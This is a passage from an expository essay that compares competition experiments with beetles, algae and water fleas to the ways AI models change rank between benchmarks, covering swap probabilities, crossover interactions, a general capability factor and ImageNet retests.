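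If genetic differences between founding groups decided the winner, large groups should give more consistent results, because large samples from one stock resemble each other more closely than small ones do. Mertz, Cawthon and Park compared large and small groups in 1976, and Griesemer reports that both produced mixed results, which supported chance births and deaths as the explanation. An experiment by Park and Lloyd also supports this explanation. Pointer and colleagues note that populations which had already won a contest were no more likely to win again, as would be expected if better genes had not caused the first victory.

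*T. castaneum* competed less well when it started from fewer founders, and Craig and Mertz (1994), in *Inbreeding effects on competition in Tribolium*, traced this to inbreeding. About 15 per cent fewer eggs hatched when the parents were inbred. Inbreeding affects small groups in general, so it changes the odds between the species but doesn't explain why identical groups have different winners.

Park's last experiment covered 25 combinations of starting numbers, and in 24 of them one species died out. In the remaining culture, which began with 4 *T. castaneum* and 32 *T. confusum*, both species were still alive when the experiment ended after 960 days, more than 30 generations. Edmunds and colleagues showed that a model with separate life stages can allow either extinction or lasting coexistence, depending on the starting numbers. They chose plausible values for the model and did not fit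 it to Park's counts, so their explanation for this one culture remains a hypothesis.

### Reversals by temperature

Park knew which climate favoured which beetle, but he had no measurement that predicted the winner in every climate. Tilman, Mattson and Langer found one for two freshwater algae, the diatoms *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna*, which need dissolved silicate to build their shells. In *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* (1981), they measured how fast each species grew alone at different temperatures and silicate concentrations, predicted the winner, and then grew the two together. *Asterionella* won below 20°C and *Synedra* won above it, as predicted.

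The prediction depends on how little silicate each species can live on. Suppose a diatom's fastest growth rate is $\mu$ per day, and it reaches half of that rate at a silicate concentration $K$. If a culture loses a fraction $D$ of its cells per day, the population holds steady when growth equals loss:

$$\frac{\mu S}{K+S} = D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S^* = \frac{KD}{\mu - D}.$$

A population keeps growing and using up silicate until the concentration falls to its $S^*$. Any competitor with a higher $S^*$ then loses cells faster than it can replace them. The species with the lowest $S^*$ should therefore win, whatever the starting numbers. The table applies this formula to the published growth figures, assuming a loss of 0.1 per day. It omits the minimum concentration needed for any growth, a small refinement in the original model.

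| | Fastest growth, $\mu$ (per day) | $K$ (micromoles per litre) | Requirement, $S^*$ (micromoles per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterionella*, 13°C | 0.80 | 2.1 | 0.30 |
| *Asterionella*, 24°C | 0.66 | 10 | 1.8 |
| *Synedra*, 13°C and 24°C | 0.75 | 5.0 | 0.77 |

*Synedra* performs the same at both temperatures. The order reverses because *Asterionella* uses scarce silicate very well in cool water but badly in warm water, where its silicate requirement rises sixfold. Its maximum growth rate falls by less than a fifth, so a comparison of the two species in plentiful silicate would have shown a modest change and missed the rise in silicate requirement that decided the competition.

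At 20°C the separate measurements showed no significant difference between the two requirements, yet *Synedra* won from every starting mixture. Competition revealed a difference too small for the separate tests to detect, because a slight advantage adds up over many generations. When models are tested one at a time, no advantage accumulates in this way, so separating two nearly tied models requires more data.

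In a second case, Montchamp-Moreau (1983) kept the fruit flies *Drosophila melanogaster* and *D. simulans* together in population cages. *D. melanogaster* eliminated *D. simulans* at 25°C, but the reverse happened at 20°C. The measured effects of temperature on each species' fertility, larval survival and speed of development agreed with these outcomes.

### Environments that keep changing

All these experiments held each environment constant while the species competed. Conditions in lakes change, and Hutchinson attributed the variety of algae there to conditions changing about as fast as one species can exclude another. He thought that the algae still compete in such a lake, and he expected competition to be severe in summer, when nutrients run very short. He suggested that it may go on continuously, with each change of conditions sending the populations in a new direction before they can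 settle.

The ecologist Peter Chesson and others have replied that fluctuation alone doesn't prevent exclusion. If one species does better on average across good and bad periods, it still wins, but more slowly. The bank's yearly swap of interest rates kept its two depositors level because their advantages were exactly equal, which is unlikely in nature. *Co-existence in phytoplankton*, a study of algae in two reservoirs, similarly describes the current view as being that disturbance doesn't make niche differences unimportant.

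In an invented example, a field has room for 1,000 plants of two species, A and B, and warm and cold years alternate. Each A plant produces four times as many seedlings as each B plant in a warm year, but each B plant produces three times as many as each A plant in a cold year. All the adults die every autumn, and each species then fills a share of the field equal to its share of the seedlings.

A and B start with 500 plants each. If every year were warm, the ratio of A to B would quadruple each year, and B would be down to about one plant after five years. With alternating years, the ratio is multiplied by 4 one year and divided by 3 the next, so it grows by a third every two years, and B is down to about one plant after 48 years. This is roughly the situation Hutchinson had in mind, since conditions change every year and exclusion in constant warmth takes five. The fluctuation delays B's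 exclusion nearly tenfold but does not prevent it.

The next example differs only in that the plants are long-lived. Only a tenth of the adults die each year, leaving 100 gaps for seedlings. The table starts with 40 plants of one species and 960 of the other.

| | Start | After a warm year | After a cold year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults die yearly: B rare | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| All adults die yearly: A rare | 40 | 143 | 53 |
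| A tenth die yearly: B rare | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| A tenth die yearly: A rare | 40 | 50 | 47 |

When all the adults die each year, A recovers from being rare and B does not, so A takes over. When most adults survive, both species recover from being rare and neither can eliminate the other, even though A is still better on average and the seasons and seedlings are unchanged.

Ecologists call this the storage effect, because long-lived adults store the gains of good years. In a warm year, B can lose at most the tenth of its plants that die. In a cold year, if B is rare, its seedlings compete with few of their own kind, so its numbers can rise by nearly a fifth. A common species can't grow this much, because most of its seedlings compete with each other for the same 100 gaps.

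*Species-specific behavioural responses to environmental variation as a potential species coexistence mechanism*, a paper on ants, lists what the effect requires. The species must respond differently to the environment, their competitive strength must vary with it, and something must protect each population through its bad periods. These conditions are not always sufficient. If B's advantage in cold years were 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, B would shrink by about 3 per cent every two years when rare and eventually disappear, despite its good years and long-lived adults. In this example, B needs a cold-year advantage of at least about 1.8 to 1 to persist.

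### A laboratory test with water fleas

Einum, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of environmental variation on stable coexistence of competitors*, tested how changing temperatures affect two species of water flea, *Daphnia magna* and *D. pulex*. They stocked 46 half-litre jars with both species and divided the jars into three groups. One group stayed at 17°C, another moved each week between 14 and 20°C, and the third moved each week between 10 and 24°C. All three groups averaged 17°C. Once a week, for up to 69 days, the researchers removed a fifth of the water and counted the animals in it.

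*D. pulex* outnumbered *D. magna* in every group. Its lead shrank as the temperature swings grew larger, because its numbers fell while those of *D. magna* did not. Solving the fitted equations with the central estimates gives very roughly nine *D. pulex* for each *D. magna* at constant temperature, and four under the largest swings.

To judge whether both species could persist, Einum and colleagues estimated two quantities. One is the overlap between their niches, $\rho$, which is 0 if they share no resources and 1 if their niches are identical. The other is the ratio of their fitness, $f$, meaning how well one would do relative to the other if both lived in exactly the same way. The species can coexist if

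$$\rho < f < \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

At constant temperature, the researchers estimated a fitness ratio of 1.17, within the range of 0.69 to 1.45 that allows both species to survive. Under the largest swings, the ratio rose to 1.64, which by itself makes coexistence harder, but the overlap fell by more than half, widening the range to between 0.31 and 3.25. Because these estimates are uncertain, the researchers also drew 500,000 sets of plausible values for each group. The ratio was within the range for coexistence in 91 per cent of the draws at constant temperature, 97 per cent with small swings and 99.9 per cent with large ones.

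The experiment supports the idea that fluctuation can make coexistence more secure. It is weaker evidence that fluctuation can prevent a species from being excluded, because the two water fleas could probably have coexisted at a constant 17°C. The experiment also used only one clone of each species. No jars stayed at 10 or 24°C throughout, so the results can't show whether *D. magna* would lead at either temperature.

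### How often a change reverses the order

As a rough count, the usual winner differs in 8 of the 15 possible pairs of Park's six climates. Among the 7 smallest shifts, where either the humidity changes or the temperature moves by one step, but not both, the usual winner changes in 3. Larger shifts reversed the order more often, as one would expect, but reversals were not rare even among the small ones.

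These rates can't be applied to other competitors. Park picked two closely matched species and a range of climates wide enough to bring one near its limit. Ecologists who look for reversals also tend to study pairs in which they expect them. When Gause changed the acidity and the food ration, *P. aurelia* won every time.

The size of a disturbance does not reliably predict whether the usual winner will change, either. Among the three temperatures Park tested, drying the air harmed *T. castaneum* most at 24°C, where its population when grown alone fell by more than nine-tenths. Yet only at that temperature did the usual winner stay the same, because *T. castaneum* was already losing most of the contests in moist air. At 29 and 34°C, it usually won in moist air, but its sensitivity to dry air was enough to make its competitor the usual winner.

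## When theory says a ranking of models should reverse

At 29°C, Park's *T. castaneum* averaged 50 beetles in moist air and 19 in dry air when grown alone, while *T. confusum* averaged 33 and 30. Each of these four numbers is the sum of four parts. The first is the overall mean of 33. The second is the species' general strength, which adds 1.5 for *T. castaneum* and subtracts 1.5 for *T. confusum*. The third is the climate, which adds 8.5 for both species in moist air and subtracts 8.5 in dry air. These three parts add up to 43 for *T. castaneum* in moist air, but the actual average was 50. The remaining 7 is the fourth part, the interaction. It is also 7 for *T. confusum* in dry air, and −7 in the other two cases.

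The same sum works for the score of model $A$ under conditions $E$:

$$s(A,E) = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_E + \gamma_{AE},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_A$ the model's strength, $\beta_E$ the easiness of the conditions and $\gamma_{AE}$ the interaction. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split the scores of medical AI agents in this way, with an extra term for luck between repeated runs, and traced about a quarter of the variation to the agents' software and its interaction with the model.

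Subtracting model $B$'s score from model $A$'s gives

$$s(A,E) - s(B,E) = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{AE} - \gamma_{BE}).$$

The easiness of the conditions cancels when two models are compared under the same conditions, so a harder test does not by itself change their order. If $A$ is stronger overall, $B$ leads only where its advantage from the interaction, $\gamma_{BE} - \gamma_{AE}$, is larger than $A$'s advantage in overall strength, $\alpha_A - \alpha_B$. For the beetles, *T. castaneum* is stronger overall by 3, and the interaction difference is 14, in its favour in moist air and against it in dry air. It therefore leads by 3 + 14 = 17 in moist air and trails by 14 − 3 = 11 in dry air.

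### How often two models should swap

Suppose that many models take two tests, that their scores follow a normal distribution on both, and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of $r$. If someone picks two of the models at random, the chance that they stand in opposite orders on the two tests is

$$P(\text{swap}) = \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}.$$

This follows because the share of pairs in opposite orders is $(1-\tau)/2$, and *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives Greiner's relation, $\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, for such data.

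The probability that two models swap places between tests depends on an angle. Let $X$ be the gap between the models on the first test and $Y$ the gap on the second, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the gaps have correlation $r$, then $Y = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are independent standard normal variables. If we plot $X$ and $Z$ as a point on a plane, every direction from the centre is equally likely. $X$ changes sign across one line through the centre and $Y$ across another, and the angle between the lines is $\arccos r$. The models swap if the point lands in either of the two wedges where the signs differ. Together the wedges cover $2\arccos r$ of the circle's $2\pi$ radians, so the probability of a swap is $\arccos(r)/\pi$.

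At a correlation of 0.9, about one pair of models in seven swaps order, so a buyer choosing between two models still has a fair chance of picking the wrong one. At 0.5, one pair in three swaps, and at 0, half do, which is the rate expected by chance.

The chance of a swap also depends on how far apart the two models are. If $A$ leads by $d$ standard deviations on the first test, its lead on the second has an expected value of $rd$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}$. The table gives the resulting chances.

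| Lead on the first test (standard deviations) | $r$ = 0.9 | $r$ = 0.8 | $r$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 46% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 32% | 42% |
| 1 | 7% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3% | 21% |
| Random pair | 14% | 20% | 33% |

Buyers mostly choose among the leading models, which are closer together than models picked at random. Two models from the whole field differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, but two from the top tenth differ by only 0.4. With a correlation of 0.9 across the whole field, a pair from the top tenth swaps roughly 30 per cent of the time, about twice the rate for random pairs. These swaps are more common because the models are close, not because they rank high, so neighbours in a crowded middle swap even more easily.

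*RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict the effects of changing a company, illustrates both points. The benchmark's ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, and the same five models led both. But the model in second place on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, where only 0.2 points separated the fourth model from the eighth.

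The formula counts every swap, including those due to luck. If 90 per cent of the variation in scores on each test reflected real differences between models and the rest were noise, two such tests would have a correlation of 0.9 even without any interaction, and one pair in seven would swap by chance. More data makes these chance swaps rarer. *STRABLE* (2026), on machine learning with tables that contain text, proves that the disagreement between two independent benchmarks of the same size shrinks exponentially as they grow, at a rate that depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. But the proof applies to two samples of the same kind of data. A larger benchmark would not remove swaps that occur because the work differs from the benchmark.

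### Gaps that change size and gaps that change sign

In 1985, the medical statisticians Gail and Simon distinguished two ways a treatment's advantage can vary between groups of patients. In a non-crossover interaction, the size of the advantage varies but the same treatment is always better. In a crossover interaction, one treatment is better for some patients and the other is better for the rest. Gail and Simon devised a test for crossover interactions, which they regarded as usually more important to doctors because only these change which treatment a patient should get.

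With two groups and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the test finds a reversal only if each treatment leads in one group by more than about 1.64 standard errors. Suppose model $A$ leads by 3 points on a benchmark and model $B$ leads by 2 points at work, each with a standard error of 1.5. The gap between them changes by 5 points, or 2.4 standard errors, which is good evidence of an interaction. But $B$'s lead at work is only 1.3 standard errors, which is below the threshold. The buyer has good reason to think that $A$'s advantage has shrunk, but much weaker reason to think that $B$ is now better.

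Non-crossover interactions can also be a product of the scale. If $A$ falls from 90 to 80 per cent correct and $B$ from 80 to 60, $A$'s lead doubles from 10 points to 20. But $B$ makes twice as many errors as $A$ in both conditions, so the ratio of their errors stays the same. Changing the scale cannot remove a crossover if higher scores stay above lower ones, because the models then keep their order in each condition.

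Plant breeders have long had to deal with crossovers, because the best variety on a good farm may be a poor choice for a dry one. Finlay and Wilkinson (1963), in *The analysis of adaptation in a plant-breeding programme*, grew 277 varieties of barley at three sites in South Australia over several seasons. They used the average yield of all the varieties at each site and season to measure how good the conditions were. They then fitted a straight line for each variety, relating its own yield to that average. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Yates and Cochran had developed this kind of regression in 1938.

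A variety with a slope of 1 follows the average. One with a steeper slope gains more from good conditions and loses more in bad ones. If two varieties have different slopes, their lines cross, and the better choice changes at the conditions where they cross. The crossing matters only if farmers face conditions on both sides of it.

The method works surprisingly well on Park's beetles. When each climate is measured by the average of the two species' separate populations, the slope is about 1.6 for *T. castaneum* and 0.4 for *T. confusum*, and the lines cross at an average population of 31. All three moist climates lie above that point and all three dry ones below it. The line for *T. castaneum* is therefore higher in moist air and the line for *T. confusum* is higher in dry air, which matches the usual winner in five of the six climates. The exception is 24°C and 70 per cent humidity, where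 *T. confusum* usually won. The method describes six known results here and does not forecast new ones, and with only two species, each one strongly affects the average used to judge it.

The method has a more basic limit for AI models, because it places all conditions on a single scale from bad to good. A mathematics test and a vision test with the same average score would sit at the same point on that scale, so the method could not show that one model is better at mathematics and another at vision.

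### Barley plots and markets

Barley trials resemble benchmarks more closely than mixed cultures do, because each variety grows in its own plot, just as evaluators usually test each model alone. Varieties can change rank between environments without displacing one another, so Gause's measurements of species grown separately are more relevant to benchmarks than his equations for competition.

Exclusion might fit the market for models better. Developers compete for a limited amount of customers' money, and a developer that earns more can pay for more training. A small advantage could then compound, like the extra hundredth of a per cent of interest in Hardin's bank.

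But customers can keep more than one model. Suppose 60 per cent of a firm's work is coding and 40 per cent is reading documents. Model $A$ gets 80 per cent of the coding tasks and 60 per cent of the document tasks right, while model $B$ gets 70 per cent and 75 per cent right.

| | Coding (60% of work) | Documents (40% of work) | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| $B$ only | 70 | 75 | 72 |
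| $A$ for coding, $B$ for documents | 80 | 75 | 78 |

Using both models gains the firm 6 points. If $A$ had been better at both tasks, even by very different margins, the firm would have gained nothing by adding $B$. An interaction therefore gives customers a reason to keep both models only if it is a crossover. This resembles Gause's remark about niches, in that $A$ can displace $B$ in coding and $B$ can displace $A$ in reading documents while both stay in the market.

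The gain has to cover the cost of a second contract and of deciding which model gets which task. If it doesn't, the firm will use only one model, and if most firms do the same, the market will look more like one of Gause's tubes. Even then, a developer that is losing customers can retrain its model or cut its price, whereas *P. caudatum* had to compete as it was.

### One general strength

The reversals among microbes came from trade-offs, such as the one between growth rate and tolerance of waste in Gause's *Paramecium*. If AI models faced equally strict trade-offs, those that scored high on one test would tend to score low on another. In practice, models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others.

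Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. It covered 12 benchmarks, from scientific knowledge to professional work, and had complete scores for 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. All pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A single component, a weighted sum of the 12 scores, captured 79 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75 per cent, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 per cent.

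The agreement is weaker on some narrower sets of tests. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected the scores of 51 models on 12 tests of the spatial and visual reasoning that a robot needs. One component explained 55 per cent of the variation, and the average rank correlation was 0.49.

A more demanding test checks whether an overall ranking predicts the order of models on benchmarks left out of it. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) gave each of several hundred model configurations a single ability score, and each benchmark a curve that converts ability into an expected score. Every curve rises with ability, so the method assumes that the order of expected scores never reverses between benchmarks. They withheld whole families of related benchmarks and compared the rankings on those benchmarks with the overall ranking.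 Across 120 withheld benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.80.

The swap formula turns these correlations into figures a buyer can use. For normally distributed scores, a rank correlation $\rho$ corresponds to an ordinary correlation of $2\sin(\pi\rho/6)$. The table also includes two medians from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, one for pairs of benchmarks on the same kind of task and one for pairs on different kinds.

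| | Rank correlation | Pairs expected to swap |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Lin, overall ranking and withheld benchmark | 0.80 | 20% |
| Zhu, two benchmarks on one leaderboard | 0.79 | 20% |
| Epoch AI, same kind of task | 0.79 | 20% |
| Epoch AI, different kinds of task | 0.68 | 25% |
| Navasardyan and Davtyan, two tests of spatial and visual reasoning | 0.49 | 33% |

So even with a strong general factor, between a fifth and a third of random pairs of models should change order from one benchmark to another. Some of those swaps are due to chance. But one operator ran all the tests on Zhu's leaderboard in the same software, so the results can't show how much the ranking depends on that software.

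The figures also overstate a buyer's chances because they compare models released over several years. New models are usually better than old ones at nearly everything, so such comparisons produce high correlations, as Epoch AI points out, but a buyer chooses among models on sale at the same time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined 19 models on five benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.82. Removing the trend over time lowered it to 0.71, which raises the expected share of swaps from 19 to 25 per cent.

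In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the uncertainty range includes no reduction. A strong general factor remains in both studies, but it is more useful for deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model than for choosing between two released last month.

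### Where trade-offs show up

Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities by subtracting the general factor from the scores. After the subtraction, 7 of the 10 correlations between the five tests were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this pattern, so it is weak evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, so a model above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. With five tests of equal weight, the average correlation has to be −0.25.

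Navasardyan and Davtyan avoided this problem by estimating general ability from nine other benchmarks. Most of the correlations between their 12 tests then shrank but stayed positive, with an average of 0.25. Reasoning about space in videos and perception across several images had a correlation of −0.36, which is better evidence of a trade-off. But this is one of 66 pairs, measured on about 40 models, so it could be chance.

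A clearer case involves specialized training. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component of the scores accounts for about half of the variation. A second, much weaker component separates models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI attributes this to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. If a Claude model and an OpenAI model were equally strong overall, the Claude model should therefore have led on computer use and trailed on advanced mathematics. The second component was only borderline significant. All ten models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer versions may not fit the pattern.

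Specialization also affected the robot tests. Two of the 12 tests measured pointing, the ability to mark the right spot in an image, and two others overlapped heavily with each other. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each of these pairs into one test, 22 of the 51 models moved by at least three places in the average ranking. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots, fell eight places, and the general-purpose GPT-4o rose nine. The ranking changed, even though the models' answers were the same, because the old average had counted some abilities twice.

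Rankings also depend on the kind of task. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), models rank in most academic subjects much as they would on a general trait, with the clearest exceptions in mathematics and physics. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many languages, found a larger contrast between understanding and text generation. On tests of understanding, differences in general strength accounted for two-thirds of the variation, and a typical model stood about 15 points from the mean. On tests of text generation, a typical model stood only about 6 points from the mean, while the typical interaction between model and benchmark was about 12 points.

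In the additive model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the variance due to strength divided by the sum of the variances due to strength and interaction. For text generation that gives about 0.19, so roughly 44 per cent of model pairs would swap order between two benchmarks, and the winner on one would be a poor guide to the winner on the other. The true rate may be lower, because some of the interaction could come from benchmarks that spread the same models further apart without reordering them.

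Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls a "deep" world, performance on very different tasks depends on a single underlying ability, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. Scores on existing benchmarks would look much the same in both worlds, although Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent one.

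If the general factor is deep, the leading model should still lead when deployment shifts to unusual work that no developer prepared for. If it is contingent, the same models lead across tests because their developers worked on the same long list of tasks, and the ranking might not hold for anything outside that list. Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark of something unusual, but outsiders can't see a model's training data, so it is hard for them to know what is unusual for it.

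A trade-off in the contingent world would also be less permanent than one in biology. A developer with more money and data can train a model for both coding and mathematics, so a weakness in one may reflect the developer's earlier priorities and disappear in the next version.

### Equal scores from different models

Two models can get the same test score for different reasons, and they may then behave differently under other conditions. Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification because the training data and the test don't determine which of many possible models a developer ends up with.

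Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a model's score is a good estimate of its accuracy on further questions from the same source if the test questions had no influence on the model, are independent draws from that source and are numerous enough. Any wider conclusion needs extra assumptions, which the person drawing it should state and support with evidence. Two models with equal scores should therefore get nearly equal results on more questions of the same kind, but the scores alone don't show that this would hold for other kinds.

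Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of short and long documents. Model $A$ gets 95 per cent of the short ones right and 75 per cent of the long ones, and model $B$ gets 85 per cent of each, so both score 85. In an office where four documents in five are long, $A$ drops to 79 and $B$ stays at 85. Where four in five are short, $A$ rises to 91. Scoring the two groups separately on the benchmark could have revealed this difference, but if the benchmark had no handwritten documents, its results could not have shown how either model handles them.

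The wording of the questions can also hide a difference between models. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes a model's performance on a question as its ability plus shifts caused by the phrasing, the settings and the surrounding context, plus random error. Most benchmarks contain only one phrasing of each question, so an evaluator can't separate ability from the effect of that phrasing. A shift that is the same for every model cancels in a comparison, just as the easiness of the conditions does. But if the benchmark's phrasing raises $A$'s score by 4 points and lowers $B$'s by 2, and both score 85, then $B$ is 6 points better over the full range of phrasings.

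Jo and Wilson also discuss models of testing that treat ability as a set of separate skills. Answering 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires both addition and subtraction. If every question on a test requires both, an AI model that can only add and one that can only subtract will fail equally often, and the test can't show which to use for a job that only involves addition.

Underspecification means that models that score equally on the original data can score differently on shifted data, but it doesn't determine how large the difference will be. Among image classifiers, accuracy on the original data has often closely predicted accuracy on shifted data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line, so models that tie on the first often nearly tie on the second.

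## Image classifiers retested on newly collected data

A different batch of medium roughly halved the growth of both of Gause's yeasts but left brewer's yeast ahead. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, got much the same result with AI models. They built new test sets for two benchmarks for image classifiers, which are models that assign a picture to a category. ImageNet has 1,000 categories of photographs, and CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs, trucks and ships. Developers had competed on both for almost ten years.

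These classifiers are long out of date, but the retest has the design needed for the comparison with Gause. The researchers kept the models and the task the same and changed only the pictures, which they chose by a set procedure.

### New pictures, nearly the same order

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew new pictures from the larger collection behind the original test. Two of the researchers labelled them, a job done by paid students for the original test. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They showed these in grids of 48 to paid online workers and asked, with instructions based on the original ones, which pictures belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture. The new tests contained 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, enough to measure each model's accuracy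 to within about one percentage point. Researchers now call the new ImageNet test ImageNetV2.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss equaled about five years of progress. The models' ranking hardly changed, as these rows from the results show.

| Benchmark and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
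| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 30 | 30 |

NASNet replaced PNASNet as the top model on ImageNet, but luck could easily account for the change. PNASNet had led by only 0.4 points on the old test, and the two scored the same on the new one to the nearest tenth of a point.

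Weaker models tended to lose more accuracy on the new tests. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points. A one-point lead on the old CIFAR-10 test therefore grew, on average, to 1.69 points on the new one. This is a non-crossover interaction, so it doesn't change the models' order.

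The later models' lead grew on the new pictures. Many researchers had expected it to shrink, because developers had spent years adjusting their models to the same test pictures, and the later models might have owed part of their lead to those particular pictures. Recht and colleagues note that the result doesn't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score on the new pictures by about the same number of points, though a uniform loss wouldn't change the ranking.

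They suspected that small differences in how people had chosen the pictures caused most of the fall. To measure the effect of such choices, they built two more ImageNet tests from the same pool of Flickr pictures. In the main new test, an average of 73 per cent of workers had agreed that a picture belonged to its category, and the models' average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower in the version with 85 per cent agreement and 2.1 points higher in the version with 93 per cent. Although all the pictures had correct labels, the choice among them moved the average score by 14 points. That is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few models built to match it. Yet in all three versions, a model's accuracy on the original test closely predicted its accuracy on the new one.

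### Training again on different pictures

While Recht and colleagues tried to copy ImageNet, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) designed *ImageNot* to differ from it as much as possible while keeping its size. They took 1,000 categories from a dictionary-like database of English nouns, excluding any that ImageNet used. For each category, they picked 1,000 pictures from a crawl of the web by comparing captions with the noun's definition. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, while the ImageNot categories are largely unrelated to one another. The two collections differ so much that a model trained to identify which one a picture came from was right 97 per cent of the time.

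Salaudeen and Hardt then trained well-known network designs, or architectures, from scratch on the new pictures. The first version of the study covered six architectures and a later revision covered nine. In both versions, the architectures ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, although accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent on ImageNot and from 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet. Each architecture's proportional improvement over AlexNet was also nearly the same on both datasets.

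An experimenter who knows the expected ranking can easily produce a result like this by accident, by adjusting the settings of a model that is doing badly until it reaches its expected rank. Salaudeen and Hardt therefore gave every architecture the same number of tuning runs and would widen the search only if a model failed to train at all.

ImageNot compares architectures that were each trained on the new pictures, whereas a buyer gets a model that has already been trained. Gause gave his *Paramecium* a similar chance to adapt when he isolated new lines for the buffered medium. The architectures also span a decade of rapid progress, so most of the gaps in accuracy between them are large. When Salaudeen and Hardt also trained them on CIFAR-10, most of the best ones were too close in accuracy to rank.

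Other evidence also suggests that the order is less secure near the top. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the ImageNet test pictures and rescored existing models. Old and new accuracy had a strong linear relation among the weaker half of the models, but were less closely related among the stronger half. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly conclude that the order of models is largely the same whether a model has to name the right category as its first guess or merely include it among five guesses, but that finer comparisons, such as the size of a lead, depend on the scoring rule.

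In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from this work that rankings replicate "to a surprising degree", while accuracies don't carry over even between similar datasets. He therefore regards rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks. He limits this conclusion to the ImageNet era, because developers train language models on unknown data and evaluators combine many tasks into one ranking.

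These studies provide good evidence that when one image classifier is clearly better than another, it stays better on newly collected data. They are little help in choosing between two models that are half a point apart.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues checked whether the pattern holds beyond rebuilt benchmarks. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on original data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a rising straight line.

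The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal curve has that share of its area to the left. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes about 2. The scale stretches the ends of the range, so the step from 98 to 99 per cent, which halves the errors, is about eleven times as long as the step from 50 to 51.

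Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each picture a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and let the chance of a correct answer be $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. If the difficulties in a test have a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy over the whole test is

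$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

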